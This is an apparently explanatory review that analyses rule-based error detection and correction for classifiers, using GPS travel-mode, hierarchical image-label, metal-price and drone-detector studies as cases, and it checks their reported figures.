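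The learner starts with an empty rule and repeats two steps:

1. It sets aside every condition that would take the rule's false alarms over the budget.
2. From the rest, it adds the condition that gives the rule the largest total of caught errors.

It stops when no remaining condition fits the budget. Suppose three conditions are available for "bus":

| Condition | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
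| The drive network's output is "yes" | 90 | 30 |
| The speed is above the limit for buses | 50, of which the drive network also catches 20 | 0 |
| The train network's output is "yes" | 40 | 15 |

The learner adds the drive condition first because it catches the most errors. That uses up the budget for the train condition, but the speed condition still fits and brings the total to 120 caught errors and 30 false alarms, as in the example above. A speed limit set at the top speed of actual bus trips can't cause a false alarm on those trips, so it always fits within the budget, though it may cause false alarms on new trips.

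The more conditions a rule already has, the fewer new errors each further condition tends to catch. This property, called submodularity, limits how far a set built by adding the best condition at each step can fall short of the best possible set. The running time of this method grows with the square of the number of conditions. The shortcut is hardly necessary for this task, because five yes-or-no networks and five speed limits make only ten conditions, and a computer could test all 1,024 combinations.

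Although the goal is precision, the learner maximises the number of caught errors. Xi and colleagues justify this by proving that the gain in precision is at most *c* × *s*, the caught errors as a share of the class's answers, as long as the rule flags no more answers than the classifier got wrong. In the example, the limit is 0.12 and the actual gain is 0.106.

But raising the upper limit doesn't always raise precision. Suppose ε is 0.08, and the only remaining condition would catch 2 more errors but raise 48 more false alarms. The learner would add it, because it stays within the limit, and precision would fall from 0.906 to 0.9025. *Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge* (Kricheli, Vo and colleagues, 2024) describes a later learner designed for a high error F1 instead, which counts false alarms as well as caught errors.

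Xi and colleagues varied ε, the limit on how far recall could fall, for one of their classifiers on test data similar to the training data. Recall never fell by more than ε, and it often fell by much less than the formula predicted. The value of ε that gave the best F1 differed between classes, which suggests setting a separate limit for each class, but they left that for later work.

### Replacing the flagged answers

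After the detection rules have changed some answers to "unknown", a correction rule can assign a new class. For example, if the classifier's answer was "bus" and the speed is above the limit for trains, a rule might relabel the trip as a drive. Each correction rule is a list of pairs of an original answer and a condition. The pairs all come from the detection rules, so the system relabels only trips it has already flagged.

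To build the rule for "drive", the learner sorts the pairs by the share of trips matching each pair that are actually drives. It drops any pair whose share is no higher than the current precision of "drive". It goes through the rest from best to worst, keeping a pair if adding it to the new rule is at least as good for rule confidence as deleting it from the full list. The learner discards the finished rule if it is no more reliable than the classifier's own "drive" answers.

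Xi and colleagues base this procedure on a theorem that the precision and recall of the new class both rise if and only if rule confidence rises. This condition is too strict for recall, because every correctly relabelled trip raises recall, no matter how many others are relabelled wrongly. Suppose that of the 150 flagged "bus" answers in the example, 70 are really drives, 30 are buses, and 50 belong to other classes. Suppose also that the classifier gave 1,000 "drive" answers, 800 of them right, and that the data contain 1,000 drives.

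Relabelling all 150 trips as drives would raise the recall of "drive" from 0.80 to 0.87 but lower its precision from 0.80 to 0.757 (870/1,150). It would correct 70 wrong answers and make 30 right answers wrong, a net gain of 40. The learner would still reject this correction, because only 47% of the new labels would be right, compared with 80% of the classifier's original "drive" labels.

### Results on five classes

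The test data came from GeoLife, a collection of GPS recordings with known modes of travel. Xi and colleagues tested three base classifiers. The CNN, a convolutional network, detects local patterns in the sequence of points. LRCN, the best published system at the time, adds layers that process the sequence in order. LRCNa is the team's own version of LRCN, with an added attention mechanism that gives some parts of the sequence more weight than others.

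Earlier studies often put pieces of the same journey in both the training and test sets, which makes the task much easier. LRCN scored 95.2% with overlapping, randomly assigned segments, but 74.7% when the team removed the overlap and kept each traveller's trips in order. The accuracies in the table below come from the stricter split. The last column was calculated rather than measured in a test, as explained in the discussion after the next test.

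| Base classifier | Error F1 | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with rules | Accuracy if flagged answers got a random other class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCNa | 0.969 | 0.751 | 0.763 | 0.804 |
| LRCN | 0.875 | 0.747 | 0.760 | 0.771 |
| CNN | 0.984 | 0.755 | 0.755 | 0.811 |

Xi and colleagues report accuracy gains of 1.6%, 1.7% and 0% relative to the original accuracy, so the 1.7% gain is 1.3 percentage points. Across six ways of splitting the data, the rules never lowered any classifier's accuracy. They left it unchanged in 6 of the 18 combinations of classifier and split, and the largest gain was from 0.760 to 0.780.

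The team did not test a black-box error predictor or a simple threshold on classifier confidence on the same trips, so the results can't show whether readable rules find more or fewer errors than the methods Xi and colleagues criticised for giving no explanation.

### Removing walking and driving from the training data

The team removed all walking and driving trips from the training data to simulate a place with unfamiliar vehicles, then tested the classifiers on all five classes. Rules learned from the same reduced data raised accuracy by 6.41% for LRCNa, 8.51% for LRCN and 7.76% for the CNN.

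Speed limits can easily catch some of these errors. Without car trips in the training data, trains probably have the highest limit, so the rules can flag a car trip that exceeds it whichever class the classifier chose. Speed limits can't catch a walk labelled as a bike ride, because walking is too slow to break any of them. Only the yes-or-no networks could flag that mistake, and they had no walking trips in their training data either.

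Xi and colleagues do not specify how they calculated accuracy in this test. The rules could not relabel a trip as a walk or a drive, because they had learned from data without those classes, and the team attributes the gain to detection. Changing a wrong answer to "unknown" raises accuracy only if "unknown" counts as right for an unfamiliar trip, or if withheld answers are left out of the calculation. Either method could be reasonable, but neither matches the usual meaning of accuracy, and the gain shouldn't be read as more trips with the right label.

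The team then added some walking and driving trips to the data used for learning the rules. With 20% of the available trips, the system reached an accuracy of about 0.65 with each classifier, a gain of 17–18%. The correction rules could now assign the two new classes without any change to the base classifier, which is useful to anyone who can't retrain it. The experiment does not show whether those who can retrain would do better by adding the same trips to the classifier's training data.

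### Why near-perfect detection corrected so little

Shakarian and colleagues attribute the small gains in accuracy to the difference between knowing that an answer is wrong and knowing which answer is right. If a classifier can't distinguish between trips in a group that is 40% bus, 35% car and 25% train, it does best by labeling them all "bus". A rule that flags all these labels as errors is right 60% of the time, but changing them to "car" would reduce accuracy from 40% to 35%. The classifier would need new evidence that separates the trips to do better than 40%.

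They prove that relabelling trips as a new class can't raise that class's precision if the share of those trips that really belong to it is no higher than the class's current precision. Shakarian (2026), in *Toward Artificial Metacognition*, cites this theorem for the broader claim that even a very accurate error detector may not lead to a correction that improves overall accuracy.

The theorem doesn't establish that claim, because it concerns the precision of one class. In the earlier example, relabelling 150 "bus" answers as "drive" lowered the precision of "drive" but added 40 correct answers overall. Accuracy rises whenever the new class is correct for more of the flagged trips than the old class was.

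This comparison shows when a correction must be possible. The old answer is right for a share 1 − *c* of the flagged trips. The other *K* − 1 classes account for the remaining share *c*, so the most common of them accounts for at least *c*/(*K* − 1), which is more than 1 − *c* when *c* is greater than (*K* − 1)/*K*. With five classes, relabelling the flagged trips as the most common true class among them must therefore raise accuracy if the rule confidence *c* is above 0.80. With 1,000 classes the threshold is 0.999, which makes Shakarian's claim much more plausible.

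The CNN's rules have an F1 of 0.984, far above the threshold for five classes. If error precision and error recall are equal, then on 1,000 test trips, of which the CNN gets 245 wrong, the rules would catch about 241 errors and raise 4 false alarms. Replacing each flagged answer with one of the other four classes at random would fix about 60 errors on average and make 4 correct answers wrong, raising accuracy from 0.755 to 0.811. The learned corrections did not raise accuracy. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for the other classifiers, and in every case random relabelling would have done better than the learned corrections.

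The correction learner's strict standard could account for part of this. The learner accepts a relabelling only if the new labels are right more often than the classifier's existing answers for that class. If those answers are right about three quarters of the time, the learner rejects a correction that fixes half of the flagged errors.

The other possibility is that the F1 scores weren't measured on the test trips. Xi and colleagues state that the rules were learned from the classifier's training data, but they don't make clear which trips they used to measure error detection. A high score on the training trips would be unsurprising, because the yes-or-no networks learned the true classes of those trips and so would often contradict the base classifier where it was wrong. On new trips, the networks would likely share many of the base classifier's mistakes, because they were trained on the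 same data.

If the scores did come from the test set, about 99.5% of the CNN's unflagged answers would be right. Yet all the evidence for the flags came from speed limits and networks similar to the base classifiers, which were only about 75% accurate. It is hard to see how evidence that good could fail to improve accuracy. The 0.984 score is weak evidence of how well the rules would work in use until someone measures error detection on trips that neither the classifier nor the rules have learned from.

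### Correction with two classes

When there are only two classes, detecting an error also identifies the correct class. *Metal Price Spike Prediction via a Neurosymbolic Ensemble Approach* (Lee, Ngu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same rule learners to a two-class task. The base classifier uses recent daily prices to predict whether a metal's price the next day will be a "spike", meaning more than two standard deviations from the average of a 20-day window.

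The conditions were the outputs of other neural networks trained for the same task. The team kept the 200 networks with the highest F1 on the training data, out of 744 candidates. Each learned rule changes "no spike" to "spike" when one of the selected networks predicts a spike. The test used the last 40% of each price series from 2020 to 2023. For each metal, the table shows the result for the base classifier with the highest F1. Precision and recall are for the class "spike".

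| Metal | Precision, before → after | Recall, before → after | F1, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt | 0.82 → 0.80 | 0.65 → 0.85 | 0.73 → 0.83 |
| Copper | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.74 → 0.76 | 0.76 → 0.77 |
| Magnesium | 0.52 → 0.53 | 0.65 → 0.79 | 0.58 → 0.64 |
| Nickel | 0.59 → 0.60 | 0.48 → 0.59 | 0.53 → 0.60 |

The rules only add spikes, so the recall of "spike" couldn't fall. The better sign of success is that precision hardly changed. Judging from the figures, about three quarters of the added cobalt spikes were real. This is slightly below the original precision of 0.82, so precision fell a little, but F1 rose by ten points. The test contains only about 60 cobalt spikes, so the gain in recall amounts to about a dozen more spikes found.

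The corrections depended on networks that made different mistakes from the base classifier. When Lee and colleagues removed the other convolutional networks from the conditions for one cobalt classifier, recall fell by 19%. Removing the recurrent networks generally made little difference. The useful networks were the same general type as the base classifier but had different settings, so even a closely related model can provide evidence that the base classifier lacks.

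### Asking for a new answer

A system can also use a flag to request a new answer instead of choosing one from a fixed list. *Error Detection and Correction for Interpretable Mathematics in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this approach for language models that turn written mathematics problems into equations. Its detection rules have the same form and use the same limit on lost recall. When a rule flags an error, the system writes a new prompt containing the original problem, the first set of equations and the conditions they violated, which a failure score alone would not identify.

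According to Shakarian, the error precision in this work was only 0.488, so more than half of the flags were false alarms. The system still solved 87.7% of the problems correctly. With the GPS classifier, each false alarm means losing a right answer, but here it leads to a second attempt, which may also be right. That attempt sends a new prompt to a more powerful language model, so some of the system's accuracy comes from that model and not from the rules.

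Shakarian and colleagues group all these methods under "metacognition", the psychological term for monitoring and controlling one's own thinking. In AI research, the term covers systems that check their own answers or decide how much computation to use on a task.

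## Rules against a black-box detector on hierarchical image labels

Kricheli and colleagues compared readable rules with a black-box error predictor for image classifiers, a comparison missing from the GPS work. They used a new rule learner that directly aims for a high error F1. On three datasets, its rules scored 2 to 9 points higher than a neural network trained to predict the same errors. But the rules could use the outputs of several extra networks, while the neural error predictor had only the image, so the result doesn't show that readable rules find errors better than a black box does.

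### When two labels clash

The base classifiers in this work give every picture two labels, a fine one such as "T-72" and a coarse one such as "tank". The true labels form a hierarchy in which each fine class belongs to one coarse class, so a T-72 is always a tank. The classifiers can break this hierarchy. If one labels a picture both "tank" and "BMP-1", which is an infantry fighting vehicle, at least one of the labels is wrong.

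Kricheli and colleagues use such clashes as conditions in error detection rules, which have the same form as the GPS rules. A rule for a coarse label can use any of the classifier's fine labels as a condition, and vice versa. The learner isn't given a list of compatible pairs, so it has to learn from the training data that "tank" together with "BMP-1" is associated with errors and that "tank" together with "T-72" isn't.

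When two labels conflict, either one could be wrong. Shakarian and colleagues give the example of a car classifier that outputs both "toyota" and "us". A correction rule might change "toyota" to "dodge", but the car could also be a Toyota, in which case "us" is the wrong label.

Two more kinds of conditions come from other networks. One uses the fine and coarse labels predicted by a secondary network trained on the same images. The other, as in the GPS work, uses the outputs of yes-or-no networks that each recognise a single class.

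The team tested the method on three image datasets. Military Vehicles has 9,444 images, which the team collected and published. ImageNet50 and OpenImage36 are 50-class and 36-class subsets of larger public collections. The base classifiers were vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches.

### A learner that aims for error F1

The GPS learner's goal was to raise the precision of each class, which is different from detecting errors well. The new learner, called Focused EDR (for "error detection rules"), chooses the conditions for each class that maximise

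POS / (BOD + FP).

POS is the number of flagged answers that are wrong, BOD is the number of flagged answers, and FP is the number of wrong answers the classifier gave for that class, flagged or not. Error precision is POS/BOD and error recall is POS/FP, so their harmonic mean, the error F1, is 2 × POS / (BOD + FP). The objective, POS / (BOD + FP), is therefore half the error F1. Kricheli and colleagues describe the two as equal, but this mistake is harmless because the same conditions maximise both.

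With dozens of conditions, there are too many combinations to test them all. The learner instead adds one condition at a time, always choosing the one with the largest share of real errors among its new flags. It continues until no remaining condition would catch another error, then goes back and keeps the version of the rule with the highest objective. In this invented example, the classifier wrongly labels 200 pictures "tank", and the learner would keep the first three conditions:

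| Condition added to the "tank" rule | New errors caught | New false alarms | Objective so far | Error F1 so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine label is "BMP-1" | 60 | 5 | 60/265 = 0.226 | 0.453 |
| Secondary network's coarse label is "artillery" | 40 | 10 | 100/315 = 0.317 | 0.635 |
| Yes-or-no network for "BTR-80" outputs "yes" | 20 | 15 | 120/350 = 0.343 | 0.686 |
| Secondary network's fine label is "MT-LB" | 10 | 40 | 130/400 = 0.325 | 0.650 |

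A new condition raises the objective only if the share of errors among its new flags is higher than the objective's current value. After three steps that value is 0.343, but only 20% of the fourth condition's new flags are errors. The GPS learner does not check this, so it would keep the fourth condition if the limit on lost recall were loose enough.

The tradeoff is that the designer can no longer control how much recall the new learner loses. It will discard any number of correct predictions if that improves the error F1, even where a false alarm is far worse than a missed error.

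The number of flags and the number of caught errors are both submodular, and an existing algorithm finds approximate solutions for ratios of submodular quantities. This algorithm is about as fast as the GPS learner.

### Scores on three datasets

For the black-box detector, Kricheli and colleagues trained a network with the same architecture as the base classifier to predict from an image whether the classifier was wrong. They ran the GPS learner and the new learner under identical conditions. All three methods learned from the base classifier's training data.

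The table gives the results as percentages. Balanced accuracy is the average of error recall and the share of correct answers that the detector does not flag, so a detector that flags everything or nothing scores 50%.

| Dataset | Balanced accuracy: network | GPS learner | New learner | Error F1: network | GPS learner | New learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military Vehicles | 80.10 | 83.45 | 84.08 | 80.18 | 82.62 | 83.17 |
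| ImageNet50 | 72.85 | 80.92 | 84.26 | 68.96 | 72.78 | 77.78 |
| OpenImage36 | 64.80 | 59.87 | 66.63 | 63.65 | 46.46 | 65.83 |

According to the paper, these scores pool the classes, so an image counts as flagged if any class's rule fires. Kricheli and colleagues describe the scores as averages across classes in a conference poster, but the output of the team's published code fits the pooled version.

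The two rule learners make the cleanest comparison because they chose from the same conditions. The new objective raised error F1 by 0.6 points on Military Vehicles, 5.0 on ImageNet50 and 19.4 on OpenImage36. The first gain could be chance, because it is small and the paper reports no repeated runs.

On OpenImage36, the neural network beat the GPS learner by 17 points, so readable rules with access to extra networks don't always perform better. The GPS learner probably flagged too little, because on a hard dataset most conditions cause many false alarms and quickly reach its limit.

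A rough calculation supports this, if the base classifier was the one in the team's later retraining test. That classifier got 57.7% of fine labels right and gave clashing labels to 3% of images. With those figures, the scores in the table imply that the GPS learner's rules caught a little over a third of the errors, while the new learner's rules caught 72–81%. The new rules had slightly lower error precision, at 55–61% compared with 61–64%.

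All three detectors were weak on this dataset, judging by the same figures. The classifier got at least one label wrong on 42–45% of the images, so flagging every image would give an error F1 of 60 to 62. The new rules beat that baseline by only 3 to 6 points, and the GPS learner's rules scored much lower than the baseline.

### The extra networks behind the rules

The team's code is on PyPI, a public library of Python software, with an example run on ImageNet50. The example's balanced accuracy (84.23) and error F1 (77.81) nearly match the paper's. The page also gives the error precision (81.65), the error recall (74.31) and the detector's overall accuracy (89.0), which is enough to work out the approximate counts.

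About 545 of the 2,100 test images had at least one wrong label. The rules flagged about 496 images, of which 405 had an error and 91 were false alarms. The base classifier's own two labels contradicted each other on only 133 images. Even if the rules flagged all 133, at least 272 of the 405 correct flags, about two thirds, must have come from conditions that used other networks.

All the false alarms must also have come from those networks, because in this run every pair of labels that the rules treated as incompatible really was incompatible, and such a pair always contains an error. Flagging only those pairs would have given perfect error precision, but an error recall of at most 24% and an error F1 of at most 39. The hierarchy therefore provided the most reliable evidence, but most of the rules' score came from disagreements between networks.

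The paper describes the networks behind the conditions as weaker models trained on the same data. In the ImageNet50 example, however, the secondary network is the large version of DINOv2, a pretrained vision transformer from Meta, while the base classifier is the small version. The large version may still have been less accurate, because the team fine-tuned it for only two passes through the data, compared with eight for the small one. But a larger network can learn patterns that a smaller one misses, and the neural error predictor used the small version's architecture.

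The secondary and yes-or-no networks learned from class labels, which every training image has, while the neural error predictor learned only from whether the base classifier was right. A classifier that fits its training data well makes few errors on it for the predictor to learn from, as with ConfidNet. Building a rule from the outputs of the secondary and yes-or-no networks takes far fewer examples than training a vision network, because the learner only has to pick a few conditions from a list.

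A fairer comparison would give the black box the same conditions that the rules use. For example, boosted decision trees could take as input both of the base classifier's labels, both of the secondary network's labels and every yes-or-no output. The trees' advantage over the rules, if any, would then show how much performance is lost by using readable rules. The reverse control would restrict the rules to conflicts between the base classifier's own labels, but they would still have outputs that the neural predictor never received.

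The comparison also omits the baseline that takes the least computation, the classifier's own confidence. In tests on four other image datasets, *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) found that scores based on the output probabilities were the best at detecting misclassified images, both for convolutional networks and for a fine-tuned vision transformer. The rules use only the label each network chose, not how confident the network was, so they may miss doubtful answers on which all the networks agree.

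The choice of conditions also affects how well these rules work in other applications, so a score for "rules" applies only to the particular set of conditions used. Shakarian and colleagues call choosing the conditions the main engineering task, since the learner produces the rules. In *Error Detection and Correction for Interpretable Mathematics in Large Language Models*, an expert wrote two families of candidate conditions. One measured how complicated the equations were, and the other measured how much ten answers to the same problem differed. Using both families caught more errors than using either one alone, with slightly lower error precision.

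The ImageNet50 scores may also depend on using a fairly weak base classifier. The classifier in the code example got 76.57% of fine labels right, compared with 85.76% for the one in the ImageNet50 retraining test. If the rules caught the same share of errors and raised false alarms at the same rate on the better classifier, error F1 would fall from about 78 to about 72 because errors would be rarer.

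### Reading the tank rule

The paper prints the rule for "tank" in this form:

error_tank(*x*) ← assign_tank(*x*) ∧ (assign_*y*₁(*x*) ∨ assign_*y*₂(*x*) ∨ …).

Here assign_tank(*x*) means that the classifier labelled picture *x* "tank". The list *y*₁, *y*₂, … contains every fine label except T-14, T-62, T-64, T-72, T-80 and T-90. The published dataset, leibnitz-lab's *military_vehicles*, has 24 fine labels, so the list has 18 entries, including troop carriers, missile launchers and a radar.

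This rule is long but easy to read. It predicts an error when the classifier's coarse label is "tank" but its fine label isn't one of the six tanks. Anyone who knows the vehicles can check it in a few seconds. The rule for "T-14" is shorter and predicts an error when the coarse label is anything other than "tank".

Reading a rule can also expose an oddity in the data. The rule for "SPA", or self-propelled artillery, accepts five fine labels, including D-30, a towed gun that the dataset may have put in the wrong group. A black-box detector would learn the same grouping without making it visible.

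But the printed rules are more complete than the ones the learner is likely to produce. They list every incompatible label, while the learned rules for ImageNet50 contained only 59% of the incompatible pairs. At that rate, a tank rule would list about 11 of the 18 labels, and the reader could no longer shorten the list to "anything that isn't a tank". The learner can leave out an incompatible pair because the classifier never made that mistake on the training images.

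The printed rules also omit the conditions from other networks, which contributed most in the ImageNet50 example. For "tank", the fine labels of the base classifier and the secondary network alone give 48 candidate conditions, and the coarse labels and yes-or-no networks add more. A condition such as "the secondary network's label is T-72" may be in a rule for no obvious reason except that it was associated with errors in training.

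A rule's length matters less for understanding a single warning, because the system can report just the condition that fired, such as "the coarse label is tank, but the fine label is BMP-1". But someone who has to approve the detector before use and wants to know everything it will flag would find dozens of conditions from three kinds of network hard to grasp as a whole, even though each condition is readable.

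### Recovering the hierarchy from mistakes

A learned rule that flags "tank" whenever the fine label is "BMP-1" also implies that a BMP-1 is not a tank. Kricheli and colleagues use such rules to recover the hierarchy as a list of incompatible pairs. In the ImageNet50 example, all the pairs in the learned rules were incompatible, and they made up 59.36% of all incompatible pairs, for an F1 of 74.5.

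They also tested the method with wrong labels in the training data. They replaced all the training labels of some fine classes with labels from the remaining fine classes, so a T-72 might be labeled "BMP-1". They then retrained every network from scratch and left out any condition that mentioned a removed class. The paper plots the results against the noise level, measured as the share of fine classes removed. As noise increased, both the recovery of incompatible pairs and the detection of errors got worse gradually.

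The paper presents this as a way to find constraints that nobody has written down. With clean labels, though, a much simpler method would work without a classifier. Every training image has both a fine and a coarse true label, so a program can list the pairs that occur together and treat all others as incompatible. That would recover the whole hierarchy, as long as every fine class has at least one image.

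Recovery under noise is a better test, because wrong labels create pairs that shouldn't exist. A program could still assign each fine class to the coarse class it appears with most often, which should work unless the noise is very heavy. Kricheli and colleagues didn't compare their method with either kind of counting. Their approach would be more useful for constraints that simple counting would miss, and they name more complicated rules as future work.

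### Retraining the classifier with the rules

The team also used the recovered constraints to improve the base classifiers. Logic Tensor Networks, an existing method, turns a logical rule into a number that measures how far the classifier's outputs break it. Adding that number to the usual training loss penalises the classifier for giving a picture two incompatible labels. The paper calls this error correction, although it produces a new classifier rather than relabelling individual answers as the GPS correction rules do.

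| Dataset | Fine labels right, before → after | Coarse labels right, before → after | Images with clashing labels, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military Vehicles | 54.35% → 62.43% | 77.24% → 82.17% | 126 → 87 of 1,621 |
| ImageNet50 | 85.76% → 86.29% | 93.52% → 93.57% | 25 → 22 of 2,100 |
| OpenImage36 | 57.68% → 60.11% | 90.15% → 91.21% | 362 → 208 of 12,002 |

Only the gain on Military Vehicles is large. On ImageNet50, the new classifier got 11 more fine labels and one more coarse label right, which could easily be chance.

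The gain on Military Vehicles is also too large to come only from resolving clashes. The new classifier got about 131 more fine labels right, but the old one gave clashing labels to only 126 images. Some of the improvement must therefore be on images whose two labels already agreed. The rules may have helped the network learn better features, or the gain may come from other differences in training, such as the new classifier's different loss function. One control would be to train the classifier with the same loss function and for the same time, but without the rules. Another would be to use the true hierarchy, which would show how much the missing pairs reduced accuracy.

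A system can avoid clashes without retraining by predicting only the fine label and looking up its coarse class. But this would also remove the evidence that the rules use, because a classifier whose labels never clash can still be wrong. Retraining has a milder version of the same effect. It reduced the Military Vehicles classifier's clashes by 31%, to 87 images, but its wrong fine labels by only 18%, to about 609, so clashes now reveal a smaller share of the errors.

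### Follow-up by the same group

No outside group appears to have repeated the comparison or published a reply to it. Syracuse University's *Error Detection Rules* page lists only papers by Paulo Shakarian's research group, on GPS tracks, hierarchical labels and metal prices. Others could run an independent test with the public code, which already produces the individual conditions that a fairer black box would need.

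The group's later papers don't settle the question either. The paper on mathematics problems cites the work on hierarchical labels but uses the older GPS learner. *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (Leiva, Ma and colleagues, 2026) replaces hand-written conditions with a single learned error score, so the evidence behind its rules is again a black box.

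## Error rules in environments the models never saw

An error detection rule learned from one set of data may not work on another, and most tests of such rules have used test data similar to the training data. Paulo Shakarian's research group later tested them on simulated drone photographs, with object detectors that were trained in one kind of weather and tested in mixtures of weather. Error rules made a poor detector much more precise, but they couldn't recover the objects it had missed. The group therefore combined several detectors, at first with hand-written conditions in the error rules and later with a learned error score. The two versions performed almost identically, and a simple vote among the detectors did just as well, so these tests provide little evidence about which conditions predict errors better.

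### Six detectors in mixed weather

*Multiple Distribution Shift* (Ngu, Taparia and colleagues, 2025) uses aerial images of a virtual city, taken at random positions in AirSim, a simulator for drones and cars. The team made six training sets of 1,000 images each. Rain, snow, fog, dust or falling maple leaves dominate five of them, and the sixth has no weather effects. Three test sets, also of 1,000 images each, mix several kinds of weather. The team trained one detector on each training set to find pedestrians, vehicles, nature and construction.

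They then learned error rules for each detector from its own training images, using the GPS rule learner with a loose limit of 0.5 on lost recall. The candidate conditions were hand-written checks, such as whether the colours inside a box are green (presumably for boxes labelled "nature") or whether a pedestrian's box overlaps a vehicle's. When a rule fires, the system discards the box. The table shows each detector's F1 in its own weather, then its precision and recall on two of the mixed test sets before and after applying the rules.

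| Training weather | F1, own weather | Precision, test set 1 | Recall, test set 1 | Precision, test set 2 | Recall, test set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effects | 0.68 | 0.35 → 0.62 | 0.27 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.54 | 0.14 → 0.13 |
| Snow | 0.72 | 0.59 → 0.61 | 0.55 → 0.50 | 0.44 → 0.47 | 0.26 → 0.25 |
| Dust | 0.70 | 0.59 → 0.61 | 0.54 → 0.49 | 0.43 → 0.46 | 0.25 → 0.24 |
| Maple leaves | 0.73 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.55 → 0.55 | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.25 → 0.25 |
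| Rain | 0.70 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.54 → 0.54 | 0.46 → 0.46 | 0.25 → 0.25 |
| Fog | 0.67 | 0.56 → 0.56 | 0.53 → 0.53 | 0.40 → 0.40 | 0.25 → 0.25 |

The detector trained without weather effects degraded most after the change, and the rules helped it most. Test set 2 contains 12,466 objects, so the figures imply that this detector drew about 10,900 boxes there, of which about 9,200 were wrong. The rules removed roughly 7,800 of the wrong boxes and only about 100 right ones. For the snow detector on test set 1, roughly half of the boxes that the rules removed were right, and its precision rose by 2 points while its recall fell by 5. The rules made no visible difference to the detectors trained on leaves, rain and fog.

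The large gain went to a detector that was still a poor choice. Even with its rules, its F1 on test set 2 was only 0.21, while the other five detectors scored 0.31 or 0.32 without any. It had correctly found only 14% of the objects before the rules were applied.

Another detector may have found some of the missing objects, since the detectors have different weaknesses. The dataset's website, Arizona State University's *Error Correction through Multimodal Interpretable Meta Conditions*, gives an example in which the snow detector has trouble telling maple leaves from pedestrians but the leaf detector doesn't.

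### Choosing which detectors to trust

Leiva, Ngu and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models*, combine the six detectors by keeping as many of their labels as possible while limiting the contradictions among them. Their system uses three kinds of logical rule, in which ¬ means "not":

- error(*i*, *c*, *x*) ← (detector *i* labels object *x* as *c*) ∧ cond(*x*). This is an ordinary error detection rule, learned separately for each detector.
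- assign(*c*, *x*) ← (detector *i* labels *x* as *c*) ∧ accept(*i*, *c*) ∧ ¬error(*i*, *c*, *x*). The system gives *x* the label *c* if it trusts detector *i* on that class and no error rule fires.
- ¬assign(*c*′, *x*) ← assign(*c*, *x*), for any other class *c*′. An object can't belong to two classes.

The learner fixes the error rules in advance from the training images. The system then only has to set accept(*i*, *c*), a yes-or-no switch for each detector and class, which makes 24 switches. It looks for the settings that assign the most labels while keeping the rate of contradictions below a limit, δ. Logicians call a search for assumptions that fit a set of observations "abduction", and here the assumptions are about which detectors to trust.

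Suppose that, after the error rules are applied, the fog detector labels 500 objects "vehicle", the snow detector labels 100 objects "pedestrian", and they disagree about 40 objects. Accepting both sets gives 600 labels and 40 contradictions, or 6.7%. If δ is 5%, the system cannot accept both. Rejecting the pedestrian labels leaves 500 labels and rejecting the vehicle labels leaves 100, so the system keeps the vehicle labels. This choice depends on how many labels each detector contributes, not on which detector is right about the 40 objects. Leiva and colleagues justify it by assuming that the detectors are well trained, so most of their labels should be kept.

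They solve the problem exactly with an integer program, a standard form of optimisation that can use yes-or-no variables. The program they print is less restrictive than the three rules because it can drop a label from one object without rejecting the detector's other labels of that class. In the example, it could get under the limit by dropping 11 labels, leaving 589. But when two labels clash, dropping either leaves the same total, so the program does not favour keeping the correct one.

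A faster greedy method goes through each detector-class pair in turn, tries stricter and looser versions of the error rules, and adds the largest batch of labels that keeps contradictions below δ. If an object still has two labels at the end, a tie-breaker keeps the one from the more confident detector.

### Hand-written conditions and their results

People again supplied the conditions for this system. One example in the follow-up paper is whether the centre of a pedestrian's box lies on the street, according to a map that labels every part of the image. The other is whether a box's area is far from the average for its class in the training images. Anyone can check such conditions by looking at the picture. But a team sent to a disaster area may have no street map of the scene, and a box's size depends on how high the drone flies.

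Leiva and colleagues added 12 test sets to the original three, with weather ranging from light mixtures to all five effects at very high intensity. The table gives F1 for some of them. The exact and greedy results include the tie-breaker.

| Weather | Best single detector | Average detector | Majority vote | Greedy method | Exact method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light mixture | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
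| Mainly rain | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Very heavy rain | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Rain, snow and leaves | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| All five, very heavy | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Average of all 15 sets | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

The exact method beat the best single detector on every test set. In the version published by the AAAI conference in March 2026, Leiva and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.6% relative to the best detector's score, which is an absolute gain of about 5 points of F1.

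The comparison puts the method at a disadvantage because a team in a new place couldn't know in advance which detector would turn out best. But it also favors the method, because the researchers describe their values of δ, typically between 0.1 and 0.3, as optimal, and the analysis they cite for this range used one of the test sets.

The greedy method beat the best single detector on only 8 of the 15 sets, and much of its performance came from using the detectors' own confidence to break ties. Without this tie-breaker, its average F1 fell to about 0.37, below that of the best single detector. Removing the tie-breaker made no difference to the exact method.

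The majority vote is a suspiciously weak baseline, since it did far worse than the average detector. Its figures also look wrong. Accuracy in this work seems to mean correct detections divided by the sum of correct, false and missed ones, which equals F1/(2 − F1). The other columns fit that formula, but for the light mixture the vote's F1 of 0.28 implies an accuracy of 0.16, and the paper reports 0.34.

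### Distances instead of conditions

In August 2026, Leiva and colleagues published a follow-up, *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models*, which drops the hand-written conditions and uses newer detectors built on vision transformers. Before such a detector labels a box, it summarises the contents as a list of 1,024 numbers. The new method uses these numbers to judge how typical the box looks.

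For each detector and class, the method sorts the features of all training detections with that label into three clusters. The average of each cluster serves as a prototype, a typical example of the class. Three are better than one because a vehicle, for instance, looks different from different angles. With four classes, each detector has 12 prototypes.

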